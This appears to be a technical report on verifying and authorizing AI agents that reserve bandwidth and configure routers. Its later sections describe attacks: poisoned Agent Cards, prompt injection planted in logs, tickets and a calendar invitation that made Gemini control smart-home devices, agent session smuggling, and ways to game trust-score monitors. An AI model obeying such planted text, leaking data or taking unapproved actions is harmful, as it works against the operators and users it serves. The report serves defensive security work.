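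The MCP server may consist of several programs, such as one that checks spare capacity and one that writes the configuration. An access token usually works for many requests until it expires, so passing it among these programs creates the same risk. The server can swap the access token for a transaction token, which fixes the details of one job: 200 megabits, `edge-7` and a unique transaction number. Somebody who finds this token in a crash report can't start another reservation with it or change 200 to 2,000. Transaction tokens are meant for use inside one company, and IDPro lists their use between companies as a gap in the existing standards.

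### Where A's name disappears

The next table follows the request to the router.

| Hop | What the sender presents | Names the receiver can check and log |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent to B's agent | Certificate, signed request, access token | A's agent and customer 417 |
| B's agent to the MCP server | Certificate, exchanged token | B's agent and customer 417, with A's agent as an earlier link |
| MCP server to `edge-7` | SSH key for `controller-b` | `controller-b` |

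A NETCONF session has no place for the token, so A's name gets no further than the logs of B's agent and MCP server.

Published designs can also drop the agent's identity before a change reaches the device. *Applicability of MCP for the Network Management* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of Huawei, Telefónica, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Nokia, includes sample code for an MCP server that configures many devices at once. The server keeps a list of devices with an `admin` login and password for each. The tool's description offers callers a "credential ID", but the code never uses it, so every caller's change arrives as `admin`. The code is only an illustration, but people copy this kind of code.

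For IoT devices on a mobile network, a SIM card isn't enough to establish what an agent is allowed to do. *6G* (2026), a proposal for an MCP platform inside a telecoms operator, points out that 5G authenticates the subscriber and the subscription but does not by itself establish the identity of each agent behind them.

### What vendors' own MCP servers do

Router makers now publish MCP servers for their equipment, and their documentation shows how far each one carries an agent's identity.

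Cisco's *Catalyst Center MCP Server* connects agents to Catalyst Center, Cisco's controller for company networks. The owner configures the server with one username and password, and every agent that connects acts with that account's permissions. The server adds no authorization of its own and doesn't enforce read-only access. In the standard local setup, agents can connect without a credential. Cisco documents these limits and advises customers to create a dedicated account with minimal permissions and keep the server off untrusted networks. One of its sample prompts ends with "Do not make any changes", but Cisco warns that the server doesn't enforce this instruction. In an August 2026 blog post, Cisco describes agents as getting read-only data from Catalyst Center, which is true only if the owner has chosen a read-only account.

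Meraki is Cisco's range of cloud-managed equipment, including switches, cameras and sensors. Cisco's *Meraki MCP Server*, still in beta, offers only read operations. Each caller supplies an API key as a bearer token, and the server doesn't support OAuth yet. Cisco warns that a resourceful agent with a read-write key may bypass the server and call the Meraki API directly, so the key itself should be read-only. Some customers accept requests only from certain network addresses, but the version of the server that Cisco hosts doesn't enforce this restriction. Once a customer allows requests from Cisco's server, anyone with a valid key can get in through it from any address.

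Juniper's server for its Junos routers can change their configurations. Over HTTP it won't start without a list of client tokens, so B could give each agent its own. But a token holds only an ID, a description and a creation date, not permissions, so every agent gets the same tools. The server uses one stored login per router, and the router records that login whichever agent made the request. Block lists reject dangerous input, such as a command to restart the router or a new root password, but they would let through a reservation of 2,000 megabits unless B had written a pattern to catch it. Juniper's server for its cloud service, Mist, can also hide which individual made a request, because Juniper recommends an organisation-wide token when people share the application.

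Of these products, Meraki could come closest to recording which agent made a request, if the owner created a separate account and key for each agent. None of them passes on the name of whoever the agent acts for. Passing on that name is easier when the system behind the tools supports OAuth. Ping Identity's *Build with AI* describes an MCP server for managing the company's login service. The server exchanges tokens for every tool call, and each exchange refers back to the administrator's original login.

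### Getting the name through to the router

The most direct fix is a separate router account for each outside agent. B could create `partner-a`, put it in a NACM group that may change only bandwidth reservations, and have the MCP server use it for A's requests. The router would then enforce a limit specific to A and log A's name. But with 40 partners and 5,000 routers, B would need 200,000 accounts, so it would have to manage them on a central login server. The MCP server would still hold a permanent key for every partner.

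*Beyond MCP*, by the network engineering firm CodiLime, describes a lab system that avoids both problems. Every device has the same three accounts, for viewers, operators and administrators. For each tool call, the MCP server sends the user's login token to a certificate service, which returns an SSH certificate that lasts 60 seconds. The certificate gives access to one of the three accounts and contains the user's name and session number, which the device logs. The device then checks each command with a central server before running it. In CodiLime's example, an MCP tool with a faulty permission label lets an operator-level user send any command, but the device still refuses the user's attempt to enter configuration mode.

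B could do the same by adding a fourth account for partners and using certificates that contain `operator-a/network-agent`. This adds two services that must stay up. In the lab, devices refuse every command when the central server is unreachable, which is safe but could lock out B's agents during an outage. CodiLime also considers NACM more robust than matching the text of commands, and suggests short-lived TLS certificates for NETCONF.

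Another option is to translate the token's scope into NACM rules, mapping `reservation:create` to a NACM group that can write reservations and nothing else. Neither OAuth nor NACM defines this mapping, so B's engineers would have to write it and keep the scopes and rules consistent. A router that ran its own MCP server could read the token directly. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Extensions for Network Equipment Management* (Zeng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a router. Operations run with the privileges of the MCP session, and the router must enforce role-based access for configuration commands. The draft, which expired in May 2026, doesn't explain how a session gets its role. IETF's *MCP for Network Management* (2026), a draft list of requirements, has only "TBD" under authentication and authorization.

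NACM also can't limit numbers, so an account that may write 200 into a reservation may also write 2,000. A gateway in front of the tools can check the value as well as the caller, the router and the time of day. In a reference design from Cisco, a policy program gives network engineers full access to Catalyst Center but lets the service desk only read from it. Gateways work with old routers because the routers don't have to change. But the router still receives commands from `controller-b`, and anyone who steals that account's key can bypass the gateway.

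Small IoT devices often have to rely on a gateway to check permissions. *HearthNet* (2026), a research system for smart homes, does this in the adapter that translates commands for each device. A central agent compares a request with the household's policy and issues a short-lived "lease" listing the agent, the device, the permitted operation with its limits, and an expiry time. The adapter rejects any command without a valid lease. The lease also refers to a particular version of the home's recorded state, so a command based on outdated information fails. Devices with a little more computing power could check permissions themselves using RFC 9200, which adapts OAuth for them with compact tokens sent over CoAP.

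B would probably do best with a gateway that checks the amounts, plus a restricted partner account on the routers in case the gateway fails.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the link is full, and A's agent asks B's agent to make room by cancelling reservation 8841, which belongs to operator C. A has no right to cancel it, but B's agent does, because it manages reservations for everyone. If the MCP server checks only whether B's agent may cancel reservations, the router will cut off C's customer, even though nobody has stolen a key and every authentication check was correct.

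Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A program with broad authority uses it to carry out a request that the requester had no authority to make. The remedy is to allow an action only if both parties may perform it:

allowed = (what A may do) ∩ (what B's agent may do)

A may create reservations and cancel its own, while B's agent may cancel anyone's, so cancelling reservation 8841 falls outside the permissions they share. The MCP server can determine this only if it receives A's identity or limits, which is the main reason to use token exchange here. If B's agent called the tool with its own token, the server could not compare the two sets of permissions.

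MCP's security guidance, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes a case in which one MCP server connects many clients to another company's service under a single OAuth client ID. A user who has already approved that ID may not have to approve it again, so an attacker's client can inherit the approval. The server therefore has to get the user's consent for each client separately.

Language models make confusion more likely because they choose which tool to call. CodiLime's *Six MCP security gaps when AI tools access network infrastructure* gives the example of an operator with read-only rights who reports a loop on a switch and tells the agent to shut down a port immediately. If the agent has a tool for this, the model may well call it. Ordinary code therefore has to check the user, device, action and values on every call. Many agent programs instead ask for permission once per tool. *Options,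 Not Clicks* (2026) notes that approving a GitHub tool to review one public issue may give the agent access to every repository the tool can reach. Approving `reserve_bandwidth` once would approve any amount on any router.

### When a person has to approve

B will want a person to decide on the riskiest changes. Yang and colleagues propose labelling each tool with its risk level, whether the router can undo its changes, and whether a human must approve them. An agent can use these labels when it plans, but a faulty agent can ignore them, so the MCP server or a gateway has to enforce them. B can't send every request to a person, because reviewing 1,000 a day at 30 seconds each would take an engineer more than eight hours. Requiring approval only above a limit, such as 500 megabits, would keep the number manageable.

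How the approval reaches the equipment also matters. In a maintenance example from Zeng and colleagues' *When NETCONF Is Not Enough*, an engineer releases a change to 312 routers in five cities with a single click on "approve" in the chat app WeChat. The click changes the task's status to "working", and the controllers begin the change. The example includes no way for the controllers to check that an engineer clicked, so a program able to set the status could start the change itself.

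A click inside the agent's own interface is weaker still, because the same program displays the question and receives the answer. Malicious code in that program could ask about one router and then change 312, or skip the question entirely. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that an agent must not treat such a click as sufficient authorization. The agent has to turn it into a decision by the authorization server, for instance through a protocol called CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication). If A asked for 2,000 megabits, it would work roughly like this:

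1. B's agent requests a token for the reservation, and B's authorization server finds that it exceeds the limit.
2. The server sends a notification to the phone of B's engineer on duty, without going through the agent.
3. The engineer reads the details and approves.
4. The server issues a token for this reservation, and the MCP server refuses to act without one.

The engineer has to work for B, because A's staff can confirm that A wants the bandwidth but can't authorize the use of B's capacity. CIBA lets the requesting program supply the short message shown on the phone, so a compromised agent could describe the change misleadingly. To prevent this, B's server should write the message itself from the requested values. CIBA also fits poorly when the need for approval arises halfway through a task, and IDPro reports that this gap has already led to a new draft.

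### Undoing a change without knowing who made it

NETCONF has a safeguard that doesn't depend on identity. In a confirmed commit, the router applies a change, then restores the old configuration unless a second commit arrives in time. The default time limit in RFC 6241, the NETCONF standard, is ten minutes. Zeng and colleagues propose routers with built-in MCP servers. In their example, a controller adds an interface with a 120-second limit, checks that the network still works, and then confirms the change.

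Automatically reverting unconfirmed changes is most useful when a change cuts the router off from its controller, because the confirmation then can't arrive. By default, the router also reverts if the session that made the change ends before confirmation, so a crashed agent doesn't leave an untested change behind. The *MCP server for junos-ops* on PyPI, an independent alternative to Juniper's server, automates the procedure. After a commit, it runs a health check, such as a ping. If the check fails, it lets the confirmation timer expire and the router reverts. According to its developer, other Junos MCP servers don't offer this.

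But the agent can't use a ping to tell A's reservation from an impostor's. The router stays reachable in both cases, so the agent would confirm either one. Restoring the old configuration can also erase changes that somebody else made in the meantime, unless the controller locks the configuration first.

### Reading sensitive data

Ending an agent's access after a set time doesn't take back data it has already copied, so the device needs to limit in advance what the agent can read. Even read-only access can be unsafe. The MCP proposal for routers by Zeng and colleagues offers a router's whole running configuration as a read-only resource, and that file may contain password hashes, keys and customers' names. The proposal requires software to remove passwords from logs and traces, but not from the data the model receives.

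NACM normally allows reading by default, so B should add a rule that denies it to agents' accounts except where listed exceptions allow it. The scopes should be equally narrow. A's agent needs to see the state of A's own reservations but not the traffic on other links, so B could give it a scope called `reservation:read-own`. Separate token audiences limit the effect of a mistake, because a token for the traffic statistics server won't give access to the subscriber database. An agent that investigates a faulty camera could get a token for that camera alone, valid for ten minutes.

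The token can also leak information, because anyone who holds a signed JSON token can read it. This is a reason to write `customer-417` instead of a customer's name. Kasselman and colleagues prefer opaque tokens where this exposure matters, and advise services to log a token's identifier or hash, never the whole token.

None of these limits controls where the agent sends the data it reads. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that data usually goes there too. Juniper tells customers to use its Junos server only if company policy allows them to send device data to language model services.

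B therefore has to be able to find out afterwards what each agent read or changed. Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for audit records, which for A's reservation would look like this:

| Required content | Entry for A's reservation |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent | `spiffe://operator-a.example/network-agent` |
| Party it acts for | `operator-a/customer-417` |
| Resource or tool | `reserve_bandwidth` on `edge-7` |
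| Action and decision | Reserve 200 megabits until midnight, permitted |
| Time and request number | 14:02:11, request `a1b2c3` |
| Security state that influenced the decision | Agent's certificate valid, no warnings |
| Later withdrawal and its cause | None |

For reads, B should add how many records the agent received and which fields they contained. The minimum covers only the action and the decision, so a query that returned one subscriber would look the same as a query that returned a million.

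The records also have to be linked. CodiLime's lab system writes a shared set of numbers into its logs, including a session number, the certificate's serial number and a request number. When a user named Bob asks for a routing summary, seven logs, from the login service's to the device's, each record part of the process, and an engineer can match the entries by searching for one number. For A's reservation, B would need the same request number in the logs of its agent, the MCP server and the router.

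Kasselman and colleagues also require that any tampering with the records be detectable. B can include in each record a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry invalidates every later one. An attacker who controlled the log server could recalculate the whole chain, so B has to keep a copy of the latest hash on another machine.

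## What can go wrong after an agent's identity has been verified?

Suppose A's agent holds a valid certificate, its signature covers the 200 megabits, and B's logs name both the agent and customer 417. B knows who sent the request but not why. The agent might have sent it because of text that a stranger typed into a trouble ticket. A signature protects a message only after the agent signs it, so it doesn't protect against errors in the agent's earlier decision to send it.

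A verified agent's decisions depend on the cards, logs and messages its model reads, and on the machine that runs it. An attacker who controls any of these may be able to make the agent act against its owner without stealing a key.

### Poisoned Agent Cards

An agent that is choosing a partner usually puts the descriptions in each Agent Card straight into its model's input, so a card can carry text meant to manipulate the model. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* simulates this with a hotel booking. Following hidden instructions in the booking agent's card, the user's agent sends the user's name, travel dates and payment details to the attacker's server. It then makes the booking normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Keysight sells the test software that runs this attack, and it describes only one simulated scenario, without a success rate. Signing the card does not prevent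 this attack, because the attacker may be the card's legitimate publisher.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, sort card manipulations into ten types and test a program called SecCard, which screens cards before an agent acts on them. SecCard first checks that the card has all the required fields. Fixed rules then look for warning signs such as invisible characters or very long descriptions. Finally, a separate language model, the "judge", rates the card as benign, suspicious or malicious. The judge has no tools and no memory, so a card that fools it can only cause a wrong rating.

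The table shows how many of 260 artificial cards the best judge (GPT-5.5) and the weakest (Mistral Nemo) caught.

| Type | What the card does | Best judge | Weakest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Gives the reader's model direct instructions | 100% | 43% |
| Ranking manipulation | Makes inflated claims so that models prefer the agent | 86% | 17% |
| Evaluator manipulation | Asks automated checkers for a good verdict | 89% | 23% |
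| Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does | 89% | 23% |
| Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless alone but risky together | 100% | 20% |
| Out-of-context skills | Offers skills that don't fit the agent's purpose | 96% | 28% |
| Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike or invisible characters | 100% | 40% |
| Context pollution | Buries the harmful part in a mass of ordinary text | 93% | 20% |
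| URL pivot | Points to a misleading address | 100% | 33% |
| Metadata gaps | Leaves out or contradicts information that checkers need | 67% | 13% |

There were 15 to 35 cards of each type, so one card changes a figure by three to seven percentage points. Across all types, the nine judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the cards, even though all had the same instructions. An operator that swaps the judge for a cheaper model must therefore test the new one. Ranking manipulation is hard to catch because it looks like advertising. One real card, for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, contains the words "Einstein should be the top recommendation".

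In a more realistic test, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 harmless cards from real websites and made ten poisoned versions of each. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 poisoned cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%).

These figures don't mean that 97% of alarms are real. If a share *p* of all cards is malicious, the judge catches a share *r* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

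share of alarms that are real = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose A screens 10,000 cards and 1% are malicious. The judge flags 97 of the 100 malicious cards and about 168 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 97 of the roughly 265 flagged cards, or about 37%, are malicious.

Even this figure is uncertain, because it rests on one false alarm in 60. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3%, which would make 77% of alarms real, to 9%, which would make 10% real. The same judge did worse on another set of 310 cards that the team had found online and labelled by hand. It flagged 5.0% of the harmless cards and caught 89.3% of the others, most of which were only suspicious. At those rates, if 1% of cards were malicious, about 15% of alarms would be real.

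If SecCard rejected cards automatically, A would turn away 168 honest agents to stop 97 malicious ones. SecCard is more useful for deciding which cards a person should read. At five minutes a card, reading the 265 flagged cards would take 22 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. Real malicious cards may also be harder to catch than the test cards, since attackers can run a card past the same public models and rewrite it until it passes. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave attackers who adapt in this way to future work, and they don't test how often a poisoned card would mislead an agent.

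A and B can defend themselves better by keeping the card's free text away from the model. A's program needs only the address and login methods from B's card, and ordinary code can read those. When the two companies set up the connection, one of A's engineers can read the descriptions and store a hash of the card. If the card changes, A's agent stops using it until someone has read the new version. Screening is more useful for agents that search a catalogue for partners nobody at their company has checked.

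### Instructions hidden in device data

A network agent has to read logs, alerts and tickets to do its job, and these may contain planted instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes such indirect prompt injection as a mismatch of authority, in which instructions in outside content influence an agent although their source has no right to direct it. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) lists system logs, the interfaces of different vendors and data that customers' phones report about themselves as places where such text could be planted. The paper favours putting agents in charge of mobile networks, but warns that text planted at the edge could spread through the entire network if all its parts share one protocol. In computer systems more generally, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues found in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that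 outsiders with no login could get misleading text into the records that maintenance agents read, and that filtering user-supplied text out of those records stopped the attack.

The best-known demonstration against a device-controlling agent needed only a calendar invitation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant, which can read a user's calendar and operate smart-home devices. The attack went as follows:

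1. The attacker sends the user an invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The user later asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's calendar agent reads out the list, including the title, and the text enters the input of the main model that plans Gemini's actions.
3. Google had foreseen that one agent might start another, so only the main model could start agents. The planted text therefore told the main model to wait for an ordinary reply such as "thanks".
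4. The user thanks Gemini, and the main model tells the smart-home agent to open the windows, switch on the boiler or turn on the lights.

Better authentication would not have stopped any step in this chain, because the user had logged in, both agents were Google's, and the windows received a command from the right account.

The team demonstrated 14 attack scenarios across Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. Some affected only the phone, such as deleting calendar events or starting a video call that showed the user to the attacker. The team ran the attacks on their own accounts, so the demonstrations don't show how often they would work on strangers. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, using a scale adapted from a car-industry standard. Those ratings rest on the team's own judgement, for instance that the attack needs only an email address and a laptop.

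Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix it. By June, Google had added confirmation prompts before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. In an example from Google (2025), Gemini finds suspicious content in a file it has to summarise, withholds the summary and shows a warning. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports that Andy Wen, a security director at Google, called such attacks "exceedingly rare" but expected the problem to last for a while.

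User confirmation is probably the most valuable of these measures for an agent that controls devices, because it can still work when a classifier misses the planted text. The confirmation question has to appear outside the conversation, because a user who has just said "thanks" may well say "yes" to whatever comes next.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a public competition in 2026 that tested this kind of attack more systematically, with 41 scenarios, some in home automation. The UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies helped design the competition.

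Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to A and B's situation, *NetInjectBench*. They gave a language model a network task, such as investigating packet loss, along with a ticket, log or chat message. The model had to choose one of six simulated tools. Four were harmless, one revealed the network's internal layout, and one changed the network's configuration. In 80 of the 130 scenarios, the ticket, log or message contained an attack. Weak attacks openly told the model to ignore policy, while strong ones claimed, for example, that a manager had already approved an urgent change. Another ten scenarios had real approvals, so a defence couldn't succeed by refusing everything. The table gives the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe action, across three models.

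| Defence | Weak attacks | Strong attacks | All attacks | Approved changes that went through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| The same, with a reminder after the outside text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Markers around the outside text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second model call that reviews the action | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | Not tested |
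| Ban on the configuration tool | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The last defence is ordinary code that runs after the model has chosen a tool. Before a configuration change, it checks that the operator's change-management system holds an approval for that tool, device and exact change, and that the maintenance window is open. If either check fails, the agent does something harmless instead, such as fetching logs. Writing "approved" in a ticket has no effect, because the code doesn't read the ticket.

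The zero follows largely from the design, since the code refuses any change that lacks a matching record and none of the attacks had one. Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that the result assumes an attacker can't alter the records. The result is still useful because it shows that the check doesn't interfere with legitimate work. The other percentages are less likely to apply to real networks. The three models were small enough to run on an ordinary workstation, and their results differed widely. With safety instructions in the prompt, Llama 3.1 took an unsafe action in 3.75% of attacks and Qwen 2.5 in 63.75%. The much stronger models available at the end of 2026 may resist more of these attacks, but an operator can't assume so without testing. Each scenario also stopped after one tool call, so the benchmark leaves out attacks that develop over several steps.

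The 5% in the second-to-last row comes entirely from read operations. The ban covered only configuration changes, and the models called the tool that reveals the network's layout in all 12 attacks that aimed to expose it. B's checks therefore have to cover sensitive reads as well as writes.

The same idea works between A and B. For example, planted text might lead A's agent to sign a request for 2,000 megabits per second when customer 417 ordered only 200. If A's authorization server took the 200 from the customer's order and put it in the token, B can compare the token with the request and refuse. But if the server copied the amount the agent asked for, both numbers would be 2,000 and B's check would not catch the error.

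### A genuine partner that misleads

Unlike text planted in a log, a malicious agent can reply to the agent it is attacking. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack called "agent session smuggling", in which a malicious agent slips extra messages into a normal A2A task before giving its answer. Because A2A agents remember the conversation, the attacker can build trust over several turns and adapt to what the victim says. A typical MCP server is less able to do this because it has neither a memory nor a model.

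Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant that asks a research assistant for market news. In one, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions that led the financial assistant to disclose its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the financial assistant bought ten shares the user hadn't asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the final news summary. The team hasn't seen the attack outside its own tests and says it doesn't exploit a flaw in A2A itself.

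Suppose an attacker has taken over B's real agent, so its messages still carry valid signatures. A's agent asks to reserve 200 megabits. B's agent asks which customer the bandwidth is for and what else that customer buys, then suggests that A change a route on its own routers to make the reservation work.

Palo Alto Networks recommends signed Agent Cards, but notes that they don't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. It considers human approval through a separate channel the most effective defence for sensitive actions. It also proposes "context grounding", in which the agent's software keeps comparing the conversation with the original request and ends it if the topic drifts. Grounding would probably catch the suggestion to change A's routes. It might miss the questions about the customer, because each one sounds relevant to a reservation.

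Operators can restrict their agents more tightly than a general-purpose assistant, because a bandwidth request needs very little conversation. A's program could accept only three replies from B: a grant, a refusal or an offer of a different amount. With a fixed format, code can check the replies, and the model never has to read free text from B. While it deals with B, A's agent should also have no tool for changing A's routers and no access to other customers' records, so misleading it would achieve little. These restrictions remove much of the flexibility that made A2A attractive.

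### When the machine running the agent lies

An organization's agent may run on computers that belong to a cloud company or an agent platform. Whoever controls that host can read the program's memory, change its input, replace the model with a cheaper one, or write a message and sign it with the agent's key. A security chip may still sign whatever the host gives it, and remote attestation doesn't by itself prove that each of the agent's messages came from a real run of the model.

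Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, argue that most schemes for agent identity simply assume an honest host. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents to make money. Their alternative is the verifiable execution trace (VET), a record of the agent's steps that outsiders can check. It works like this:

1. The agent's developer publishes an identity document. It lists the model, the tools, hashes of the code that prepares requests and reads replies, and the method for verifying each part. The hash of the document becomes the agent's identifier.
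2. While the agent runs, it collects a proof for every call to the model or a tool.
3. The verifier checks each proof, and checks that the steps fit together, so that a tool's result reappears unchanged in the model's next input.

A host has to forge at least one of the proofs to fake a trace. If the chance of forging any single proof is at most *ε*, the chance of successfully faking a trace of *n* steps is at most *nε*. With strong cryptography, *ε* is so small that this chance is negligible even for a trace of thousands of steps.

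The difficult part is obtaining proofs from a model that runs on another company's servers. Grigor and colleagues mostly use "web proofs", in which the agent's program and an independent notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the model's provider, so the program can't invent a reply. The notary signs a commitment to the content without seeing it. The program can then show the verifier some parts of the exchange and hide others, such as its API key.

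The alternatives rely either on trusted hardware (a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't normally read or change) or on a mathematical proof that a computation was correct.

| Method | Suits | Time compared with no proof | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web proof | Models and tools on the web, with secret data | 1.15 to 1.8 times for the first message, about 2 to 8 times by the 32nd | The notary and the web service |
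| Relay in trusted hardware | The same, with data that isn't secret | Up to about 1.2 times | The chip maker and the web service |
| Model in trusted hardware | Models on the host's own machines | Up to about 1.3 times | The chip maker |
| Mathematical proof | Very small programs | 100 to 10,000 times | Nobody beyond the cryptography |

In the tests, a call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds without a proof. With a web proof, the first message took 2.5 seconds and the 32nd took 6.6 seconds. The delay grows because the agent resends the whole conversation each time, so summarising older messages would limit it. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a reservation that lasts until midnight, but they make web proofs too slow for rerouting traffic around a broken link. Trusted hardware is faster, but researchers have extracted keys from it.

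VET has limits, most of which Grigor and colleagues acknowledge. The host can withhold or delay a result, and it can reuse an old proof unless B's request includes a random number that must appear in the trace. Even then, the host could run the agent ten times and send only the answer it prefers. VET also assumes that the model's provider and the tools behave honestly. If planted text misled the model into a wrong decision, the trace would still prove that the right model and tools produced it.

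A and B don't need VET for an ordinary reservation. If A runs the agent on its own machines, the host is A itself, and B has a contract with A. VET would be more useful if several operators let one supposedly neutral agent divide the capacity of a shared cable, since each would want evidence that the company hosting the agent hadn't interfered. It might also help an operator that rents its agent from a platform. For most other cases, trusted hardware without full traces is an easier step, provided the attestation covers the agent's program and not just the machine's firmware.

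### Trust scores and monitoring

B could also watch how A's agent behaves over time. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, turns such observations into a trust score between 0 and 1, which an identity provider computes from nine factors. Agents may not report their own scores. An agent scoring above 0.8 becomes eligible for sensitive operations such as payments, one between 0.6 and 0.8 may carry out normal operations, and one below 0.2 is blocked.

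The weights show what such a score can detect. The right-hand column gives the likely effect if planted text takes control of A's agent while the agent still has its key and runs well.

| Factor | Weight | Would the takeover lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Successful signature checks | 25% | No |
| Uptime | 15% | No |
| Completed actions | 15% | No |
| Security alerts | 15% | Only after something raises an alert |
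| Compliance with a framework | 10% | Probably not |
| Isolation of the program | 10% | No |
| Age and history | 5% | No |
| Consistent behaviour | 3% | Yes, if the behaviour visibly changes |
| Feedback from people | 2% | Only after someone complains |

If a provider noticed that the behaviour of an agent with a perfect score had changed completely, factors worth 80% of the score in Fane's proposal would stay the same. Even if the factors for consistency and security alerts both fell to zero, the score would be 0.82. The proposal subtracts another 5% for a first change in behaviour, leaving about 0.77, which is still enough for normal operations. The provider may suspend the agent, but the proposal doesn't require it.

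The formula can also overrate new agents. It leaves out any factor that has no data and divides that factor's weight among the others. If applied literally, it would give a perfect score to an agent whose record contains only valid signatures. B would need a minimum amount of history before relying on the score.

A deeper problem with judging agents by their behaviour is that the same language model can respond differently to the same input, and a routine model upgrade at A may change its agent's habits overnight. A monitor that tolerates this variation will miss subtle attacks, and a stricter one will raise false alarms. If A's agent sends 1,000 requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, B gets five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. If the agent goes wrong twice a year, about one alarm in 900 is real.

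An attacker can also imitate normal behaviour. Someone who has seen A's past requests knows that it usually asks for 100 to 300 megabits in the early afternoon, and can ask for the same. Or they can behave well for months to earn a high score and then misuse it once.

Monitoring works better when it measures the effects of requests instead of their style. B can add up everything A has reserved on all links and compare the total with the limit in the contract. An impostor that reserves link after link will reach that limit, even if each request looks ordinary. B can also count refused requests, requests for links A has never used, and reservations that carry no traffic. These simple rules don't need a model of A's agent.

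If B responded to an alarm over one odd request by suspending A's agent, an attacker could plant text that provokes such a request during an outage, when A needs extra capacity. B could instead let small reservations through and send large ones to its engineer on duty until someone at A has explained the change.

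## How well are agents authenticated in practice?

Researchers who scanned the public internet during 2026 found that many agents and tool servers don't check their callers at all. The scans covered only public servers, and probably few of those belong to network operators. Two incidents from early 2026, one involving firewalls and the other robot vacuum cleaners, give some evidence about devices.

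### What MCP servers ask of a caller

The largest count covers MCP servers, through which agents call tools. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They searched for signs of MCP, such as an `mcp-session-id` header, and found 28,715 addresses. A program then sent each address the opening message of an MCP session, and 7,973 replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that one wasn't an MCP server.

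| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who finds the address of a server in the first row can call its tools, and the risk depends on what those tools do. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations that didn't appear to hold anything sensitive, but one was a company's customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal. Any caller could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and physical addresses. The team doesn't report how many open servers it examined, so this case doesn't show how common such exposures are.

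The servers with fixed keys are better protected, but they have the usual weaknesses of API keys. Fewer than a third of the servers have a method designed to give each caller a separate, limited permission.

MCP's short history partly explains this. Its first edition, from November 2024, grew out of tools that ran on the user's own computer, and it didn't require remote servers to authenticate anyone. The March 2025 edition added OAuth, and the June edition required servers to check that a token is meant for them. Developers who built servers early may never have updated them.

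### Why every server in the test failed

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. The 119 were not a random sample and made up only 4.9% of the 2,428 that the scan found, so the result does not show that all MCP servers with OAuth are flawed.

The test needed servers on which a new client program can register itself automatically, because registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. Only 1,118 servers advertised this feature. The team then removed most of those:

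| Reason for removal | Servers |
|---|---|
| Duplicate of another server | 387 |
| No authentication needed after all | 32 |
| Automatic registration advertised but missing | 50 |
| Connection or test failed | 207 |
| Strict company access controls | 316 |
| Login "completed" without any user taking part | 7 |
| Left for testing | 119 |

The researchers found flaws in all 119 servers they tested, but strict access controls kept them out of another 316, as good authentication should. If none of those 316 had flaws, the share of flawed servers would fall from 100% to 27% (119 of 435). The researchers also didn't test the 1,310 servers without automatic registration, which can't have the most common flaw because it is a fault in automatic registration. A network operator's server would probably fall into one of these untested groups.

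The result is therefore strong evidence about servers that let anyone's program sign up, but weak evidence about other servers. The table shows how many of the 119 servers had each flaw.

| Flaw | Servers |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| The server accepts logins without PKCE, a safeguard against stolen codes, or with a weakened form of it | 81 |
| The approval page doesn't show where the login result will go | 72 |
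| The server sends login results to an address the client never registered | 28 |
| The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| The server requires PKCE from its clients but doesn't use it with the service behind it | 12 |
| An attacker can change a return address inside a forwarded request | 7 |
| A one-time code works twice | 6 |
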